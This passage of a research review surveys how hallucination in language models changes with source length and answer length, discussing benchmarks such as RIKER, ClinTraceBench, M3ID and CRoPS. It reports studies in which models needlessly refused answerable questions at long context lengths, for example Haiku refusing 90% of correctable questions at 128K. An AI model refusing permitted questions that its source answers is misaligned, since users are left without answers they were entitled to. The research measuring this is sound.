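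These results suggest that a source helps at any length. The facts are invented and nearly impossible to guess, so without the source the models would have scored close to zero. But a source doesn't remove all errors. Sonnet missed up to a third of the facts at 512K, even though it didn't need to recall any of them from its weights.

Eliav also asked for facts that the text never gives. In 5,760 answers, no model invented one. He points out that a model that refused every question would get the same result. But blanket refusal can't be the whole explanation, because the models answered most of the recall questions correctly. At 128K, Haiku recalled over 80% of the facts in three formats.

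Greater length made these models worse at using the source, but they responded by declining to answer too often instead of inventing answers. Some questions contained a false statement, such as a wrong width for a star, and asked whether it was right. The source gave the true width, so the model could have corrected it. Haiku refused none of these questions at 2K tokens and 90% at 128K. Sonnet's refusals rose from 15% at 2K to 79% at 512K, and Gemini's from almost none to 25%. About three-quarters of Sonnet's errors on recall questions with Markdown lists at 512K were also refusals.

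### Recognising that something is missing

The two sets of results probably differ partly because RIKER's missing facts are harder to recognise as missing. Its absent names come from the same pool as the names in the documents, and a detail that one document omits, such as a lease's pet deposit, may appear in others. Eliav asks for unstated facts about an entity that does appear, and the source may contain fewer plausible substitutes for these. The models also differ, but the two Qwen models in his test invented nothing either, so the strength of the Claude and Gemini models can't be the only explanation.

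*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) supports this explanation. Four models received legal questions with passages that did not contain the answer. When the passages were random, the models correctly declined to answer 95% of the time. Across all types of unhelpful passage, the average was 82%, because passages on a similar topic misled the models more often. Longer collections of related documents should contain more such passages.

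Models have the same problem with medical records. *ClinTraceBench* (2026) tests models on 1,500 questions about facts that a patient's record never states. The table gives the share of questions on which each model correctly responded that it lacked the information.

| Model | No record | Last visit only | Full record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 0.0% | 99.4% | 90.7% |
| Claude Sonnet | 20.4% | 92.6% | 74.7% |
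| DeepSeek | 35.5% | 88.3% | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 68.5% | 89.5% | 69.8% |

All four models did better with a record than without one, but adding the earlier visits lowered their scores by 9 to 20 points. The correct response was the same in every case. Since earlier visits also contain related conditions and treatments, the test can't separate the effect of length from that of similar material.

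*Can LLMs Reason Over Long Horizons?* (2026) found a similar effect with other clinical questions. Averaged over four models, accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 14.8% with the full record to 33.5% when a search step shortened the source to passages selected by meaning. But this search sometimes left out information the model needed. Accuracy on answerable questions was 50.2% with it and 63.1% with a method that combined several kinds of search.

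Hallucination can also increase with a longer history outside document tests. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as they worked through tasks by typing commands. As the number of earlier commands grew, hallucination rose most on questions designed to test how models handle uncertainty, and little or not at all on other kinds of question. But the program removed the middle of any history longer than 60,000 characters, so the models may have made more mistakes because information was missing rather than because they had more to read.

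These results fit the prediction that models fabricate more when it is harder to tell that the answer is missing. Training also seems to matter a great deal. At 32K, GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B correctly answered 91% and 90% of RIKER's questions about facts in a single document, but GLM's fabrication rate was 3.4% and Llama's was 49.5%. Llama is about as good as GLM at finding facts, so its higher rate must come from failing to notice that the answer is missing or from guessing anyway. RIKER's results don't show which. Repeating the test at several lengths, with a stated penalty for wrong answers, could help to separate the two.

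### More text without more information

*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) isolated the effect of length by adding filler between the evidence and the question, without changing the evidence. With 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B could still recite the evidence word for word for 970 of 1,000 exam questions, but its accuracy on those questions fell by 24.2%.

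When the researchers masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, Llama still lost 21 percentage points on the exam questions and 50 on simple sums. Masked tokens receive no attention weight, so the dilution described by the softmax formula can't explain these losses. The only remaining difference was the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues think models handle large distances poorly because training biases them towards certain positions. Dilution may matter more at greater lengths. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) cites it as the cause of failures to find the right document among a million tokens.

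Two of the three commercial models tested were much less affected. With 30,000 blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the exam questions and Gemini 2.0 lost 3.9. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on the same questions, but no more than 6 on any of the other three tasks. These losses of accuracy are not necessarily due to fabrication. In one example with 25,000 spaces, a model copied out the equations x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, worked out that x2 was 100, and then concluded that x3 could not be determined because x2 was unknown. This error is more like the needless refusals in Eliav's test than an invented fact.

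The content of the extra text can matter more than its length. In *Dynamic Context Selection for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), the models received every passage they needed plus one misleading passage. Answer quality fell by 13.5% on questions that required three reasoning steps and 14.4% on those that required four, and a second misleading passage lowered it further, although one or two passages add very little length.

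*Harnessing the Unseen* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of whether memory overrides a long source. The researchers chose questions that a model always answered the same way from memory, then gave it a passage that either agreed with that answer or contradicted it. They varied only the amount of irrelevant text around the passage. As the input grew, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B gave the remembered answer more often, even when the passage contradicted it. Llama's performance differed by up to 10 points between passages that agreed with its memory and passages that contradicted it.

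A second experiment, by Fu and colleagues, links this to distance. It used STRING, a technique that makes a model treat distant tokens as if they were closer. The models got better at using passages that contained the answer. But when the passages didn't contain it, the models more often took a wrong answer from them instead of giving the correct one from memory. Making the source more influential therefore had the same drawback as context-aware decoding, which amplifies the source whether or not it is useful.

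These results support the prediction that a model's prior has more influence when the source is long. They don't show that uncertainty is the reason, because the models' remembered answers were consistent. The effect may also be smaller in newer models. In *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single supplied source about 94–100% of the time, whether or not they were sure of their own answer. That study didn't vary length, so it shows only that models usually follow the source when the input is short.

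To test the fallback explanation properly, we would need to measure whether the correct answer's PMI falls towards zero as we add irrelevant text. Liu, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Pointwise Mutual Information as a Performance Gauge for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, found that models answered more accurately when the PMI between the source and the question was higher. But this PMI measures how well the source predicts the question, not how much the source influences the answer.

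RIKER's invented answers could provide another test. If a model gives an amount typical of leases in general, it is probably using its language prior. If it gives an amount copied from a similar lease in the source, it has more likely confused two documents. Roig reports how often models invented an answer, but not which kind.

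## Does hallucination increase as the answer gets longer?

Longer answers contain more hallucinations, mainly because they make more claims. In most of the models tested, the error rate per claim is also higher later in the answer than at the start. Models that describe images rely less on the image as they write, but this alone doesn't show that they are hallucinating, because the text so far may already contain what the image shows. The best-supported explanation for the higher error rate is that the model keeps writing after it runs out of things it can recall or recognise. In the experiments below, a hallucination is content that isn't supported by the image or document the model was given, or a false statement if the model answered from memory.

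### More claims or a higher error rate?

Suppose 3% of a model's claims are false and the errors are independent. An answer with 10 claims has a 26% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97¹⁰), and an answer with 30 claims has a 60% chance, even though the model is equally reliable throughout. This probably explains much of the length effect that Agnimo and colleagues found on RAGTruth, where a single unsupported span was enough for an answer to count as hallucinated.

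Longer image captions have more chances to include an error, and their error rate per object can also be slightly higher. Favero, Zancato and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Modal Hallucination Control by Visual Information Grounding*, asked the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA for ordinary captions and for detailed ones, which were about twice as long. The share of captions that mentioned at least one absent object rose from 17.5% to 35.6%, while the share of mentioned objects that were absent rose only from 8.1% to 10.1%. If a caption twice as long mentioned twice as many objects at the original error rate, 32% of captions would contain an error (1 − 0.825²). On that assumption, most of the increase comes from having more chances to be wrong.

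Models also make a higher proportion of unsupported claims in longer answers when they answer from memory. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people and changed only the requested length. An automatic checker compared each claim with Wikipedia and, if necessary, with search results. About 5.5% of the claims were unsupported in 100-word biographies and 9.5% in 500-word ones. If the first 100 words of a long biography are as accurate as a short one, about 10.5% of the claims in the other 400 words must be unsupported, nearly twice the initial rate. For descriptions of things other than people, the overall rate rose from 1.9% to 3.1%.

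However, the hallucination rate doesn't climb steadily. In the biographies, 97% of the claims in the first sentence were correct, compared with 92% in the second and 91% in all sentences after the first. The first sentence usually gives a person's occupation and date of birth, which are easier to get right than later details. Some of the measured decline may also come from the checker, because true but obscure details are harder to confirm.

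### The fading influence of the image

A captioning model could hallucinate more towards the end because it relies less on the image. Favero and colleagues tested for this by running the model twice at each step, with and without the image, and keeping the caption so far in both runs. They measured how far apart the two predictions were with the Hellinger distance:

H(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)²)

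Here p is the distribution with the image, q is the distribution without it, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. The distance is 0 when the predictions are identical and 1 when they have no likely token in common. Suppose a photograph shows a toaster, and the model gives "toaster" a probability of 0.90 and "fridge" 0.10. If these probabilities are reversed without the image, the distance is 0.63. If they are 0.55 and 0.45 with the image and reversed without it, the distance is 0.07.

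The average distance fell as LLaVA's captions grew. An exponential curve fitted to the results shrinks by about 1.6% per token, which halves the distance every 43 tokens. A second measure was where the model's preferred token ranked when the model ran without the image. After about 30 tokens, that token usually ranked at or near the top. Ren and colleagues found a similar but uneven decline in Kullback–Leibler divergence, from 1.36 at the first token to 0.42 by the thirteenth.

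The captions mentioned few objects that weren't in the image near the start, and more toward the end. This fits the idea that the model falls back on its language prior, but the results give only the number of absent objects at each position, not their share of all the objects mentioned there.

Newer models may follow a different pattern. In *HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026), people checked about 104,000 sentences, most from captions by models including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Errors were most common in the second to fourth sentences. Closing sentences had fewer, and many of them describe only the general mood of a picture, which leaves less to get wrong. Even so, a steady loss of the image's influence would not by itself produce this pattern.

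### Does less dependence mean more hallucination?

A model can depend less on its source without becoming less accurate. One of LLaVA's captions describes a man, probably a chef, standing in a kitchen. The word "chef" already makes "kitchen" likely, so the model's predictions with and without the image agree. "Kitchen" is still correct and is there because of the image. Favero and colleagues acknowledge that fading dependence on the image isn't a problem if the caption already contains the relevant information.

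Some fading is in fact unavoidable. The mutual information between a source x and a text of k tokens is the sum of what each token adds:

I(x; y₁, …, yₖ) = I(x; y₁) + I(x; y₂ | y₁) + … + I(x; yₖ | y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

The total information an answer carries about its source can't exceed the source's entropy. Suppose a source settles five independent yes-or-no questions, each equally likely to go either way. Its entropy is 5 ln 2, or 3.47 nats, and a faithful writer can convey all of it in five statements. An answer of 10 statements therefore averages at most 0.35 nats per statement, and an answer of 50 averages at most 0.07. The statements after the first five can all be true restatements or inferences, but they add no information about the source beyond what the writer has already said.

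A photograph contains far more than five facts, but a model can recognise and name only some of them, so the distance should fall in good captions as well as bad ones. To test whether the prior causes hallucination, researchers could compare correct and invented objects at the same position in captions of the same length. If it does, the invented objects should depend less on the image. Favero and colleagues instead plotted the average distance and the number of invented objects separately.

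### Correcting more strongly as the text grows

Favero and colleagues did go beyond correlation by restoring the image's influence. Their method, M3ID, adds a multiple of each token's PMI to its log probability:

score(y) = log p(y | image, text so far) + (e^λt − 1) · PMI(y)

where t is the number of tokens written so far. This is context-aware decoding with a weight that grows. With λ = 0.02, the weight is 0.22 after 10 tokens, 1.0 after 35 and 6.4 after 100. The program leaves out the correction whenever some token already has a probability of at least 0.3, so that it doesn't penalise obvious words.

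The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA. "Coverage" is the share of objects in a picture that the caption mentions. The second row uses van der Poel and colleagues' conditional PMI, with the image in place of the article, and the third row uses a correction with a constant weight.

| Method | Ordinary captions: absent objects | Ordinary captions: coverage | Detailed captions: absent objects | Detailed captions: coverage |
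|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 8.1% | 53.3% | 10.1% | 71.1% |
| Conditional PMI | 6.7% | 51.5% | 9.8% | 70.1% |
| Constant weight | 6.3% | 55.2% | 10.1% | 69.9% |
| Growing weight | 5.9% | 55.1% | 8.8% | 67.4% |

On ordinary captions, a constant weight worked almost as well as a growing one. On detailed captions, only the growing weight clearly helped, as expected if the prior does more harm later in the text. But it also lowered coverage by almost four points, and for the 13-billion-parameter model the differences between methods on detailed captions were within the variation between runs. A stronger correction, with λ = 0.1, raised the share of absent objects in ordinary captions to 7.2% and reduced coverage to 45.5%. In one case, too strong a correction led the model to describe a dog on a leash but omit the man beside it, because the text made the man too predictable.

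In the same experiments, the growing weight reduced absent objects from 8.0% to 6.4% when it applied to every token, and to 5.8% when it applied only to tokens the model was unsure of (those below the 0.3 threshold). This slightly favours the view that the prior does harm mainly where the model is uncertain, but the gap is small, and a correction seldom changes a confident choice anyway.

*CRoPS* (Anand, Jha and colleagues, 2026) confirmed that the image's influence fades and pointed out a weakness in this kind of correction. Like context-aware decoding, M3ID has no effect where the predictions with and without the image are the same, however large its weight. For example, if an early sentence wrongly mentions a dining table, both predictions will favour chairs, and comparing them doesn't reveal that the image contains neither a table nor chairs.

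CRoPS removes the most important words of the prompt and the caption as well as the image. The prediction from what remains stays different from the normal one throughout the caption, so subtracting it continues to have an effect. CRoPS also makes a second comparison, in which the model sees only the least important parts of the image. The next table shows the share of detailed captions that mention at least one absent object.

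| Model | Random sampling | M3ID | CRoPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 57.0% | 47.1% | 39.5% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 37.4% | 36.1% | 33.2% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33.2% | 28.8% | 26.9% |

Coverage barely changed, so the captions did not improve by leaving objects out. The evidence that the method specifically fixes late errors is weaker. Anand and colleagues scored whole captions and did not report errors by position. When they used only the comparison without the important words, the share of absent objects fell from M3ID's 12.4% to 10.8% for LLaVA-1.5 but hardly changed for the other two models, so much of the overall gain must come from combining two comparisons.

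### The end of a long summary

Text-only models also show a decline. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The long summaries could be up to 30% of the article's length. The researchers split each sentence into single claims, and a separate model estimated how well the article supported each one. They averaged these scores over each fifth of the summary. The table below averages their results over the eight article lengths.

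| Model | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.82 |

Summaries by Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4o mini became less faithful towards the end, as Llama's did. Llama showed the same decline when summarizing scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. Mistral wrote long summaries without this decline, so length alone can't be the cause.

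The number of tokens written doesn't explain Llama's results well either. A summary of an 8,000-token article could be eight times as long as a summary of a 1,000-token article, yet the fourth fifth of the summary scored 0.69 for both. Only the last fifth differed much, scoring 0.61 for the longest articles and 0.69 for the shortest. If faithfulness fell steadily with every token, the longer summary would have become much worse well before the end.

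One possible reason for the decline is that summaries put the most important points first and end with minor ones. Yang and colleagues checked this against human-written summaries of news articles. Llama's score fell below 0.6 in the final part, while the human summaries' scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, so a decline is not inherent in summarising. However, these human summaries are based on lists of highlights, which don't need a conclusion. A model's closing sentence may combine several parts of the article, and a checker that compares each claim with one passage at a time could give it a low score even if it is sound. Saito and colleagues also found that models used as checkers tend to accept the opening sentences of a caption whether or not they are right. If text checkers do the same, the real decline is smaller than the measured one.

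Yang and colleagues suspect that the models attend too much to their own text. In a comparison of only two models, Llama gave the last sentence of a summary nearly four times as much attention as the first or middle one, while Mistral's attention was more even.

Their tests of remedies are more informative. AdaCAD, which suppresses the prior, raised Llama's average score over the first four fifths of the summary from 0.74 to 0.80 but left the last fifth at 0.64. Either the errors at the end don't come from the prior, or the correction had weakened by then, as the source's influence had. Summarising the article in pieces and merging the results worked better, raising the last fifth to 0.75. Small differences between these scores are unreliable, because the uncorrected model's fourth fifth scored 0.73 in this test but 0.66 in the main one, with articles of the same length.

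### Running out of reliable material

Zhao and colleagues tested whether the amount of preceding text affects accuracy. GPT-4o wrote a section of about 200 words on a person's career after a section on the person's early life. When the early-life section grew from about 100 to 400 words, the accuracy of the career section fell only from 92.5% to 92.3%. A longer section on personal life made no difference either.

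They then kept the total length at about 400 words and varied how much the model had to write on each topic. Answers that covered both early life and career, with about 200 words on each, were 88.3% accurate. Answers that used all 400 words on one of the two averaged 86.0%. The other pairs of topics gave similar gaps, of 2.3 to 2.9 points. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model uses its most reliable facts first and then adds details it is less sure of. They tested only GPT-4o and did not measure its confidence, so the claim that it is less sure of the later details is an inference. But the result fits the missing-facts argument, since the details the model adds last are probably those that were rare in the training data.

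Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion about images in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*. They propose that the model tries to describe the image completely without repeating itself, so it starts inventing objects once it has mentioned those it can recognise. For three models and 500 photographs, they recorded where in a caption each invented object appeared, as a fraction of the caption's length. In separate experiments, invented objects appeared earlier when they cropped the photographs to about a third of their area, and when they put two sentences describing the photograph into the prompt and asked for other details.

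The cropping experiment is the better evidence because it adds no text. Adding two sentences to the prompt puts more text between the image and the caption, so the image's fading influence would also lead to earlier errors. However, cropping may make the remaining objects harder to recognise, which could cause early errors for a different reason.

Zheng and colleagues also asked for each description in five different ways. About 70% of the invented objects appeared in more than one of the five answers, so the inventions tend to recur for a given picture rather than occur at random.

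Running out of material explains the summaries less well, because a model that condenses an article to less than a third of its length still has plenty of supported content to use.

### Errors that lead to more errors

A rival explanation is that one false statement makes the next more likely, because the model continues from its own text. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) gives early examples. In one, GPT-4 wrongly answered that 9677 is not prime and justified this by claiming that it equals 13 × 745. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor. Over three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions, GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false justifications when asked about them separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%.

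The questions were designed to produce such errors, because both models almost always answered yes or no before reasoning. Asking the models to reason step by step removed most of the wrong answers. The correct answer to the follow-up questions was nearly always "no", so a model inclined to say "no" would seem to know more than it did.

In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) tested whether errors spread by editing 111 answers in which one of three newer models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and let the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing it with a different wrong fact worked just as well, so the drop is not strong evidence that errors spread. Among the 97 answers where the model continued after both replacements, 45% had a later error after the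 correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one.

The drop in errors may therefore have little to do with truth. The researchers selected answers in which another error followed the first, so almost any new continuation was likely to contain fewer errors. When asked the question on its own, the models answered correctly in only 2 of the 111 cases, so they were not staying consistent with a mistake they could have recognised.

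Zhao and colleagues ran the reverse experiment, putting false details such as a wrong birth date into the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies. The accuracy of the second sentence fell by only 0.5 points, and the text after the first sentence was, as a whole, as accurate as before. In unedited biographies, a false claim was slightly more likely just after another false claim, but the correlation was only about 0.1 and disappeared within a few claims. This correlation is too weak to explain the decline in accuracy over 500 words.

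Errors seem to build up in long tasks with many similar steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models performed better when they saw only their most recent steps. The researchers attribute this to the models seeing fewer of their own mistakes, but a shorter history also means less text to read, and the test can't fully separate the two effects. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), the same research found that past errors caused further errors in small and large models, but not when the models reasoned before each answer. The task was to look up numbers and keep a running total, so the result may not apply to summaries or biographies, where a sentence can be true even if the one before it is false.
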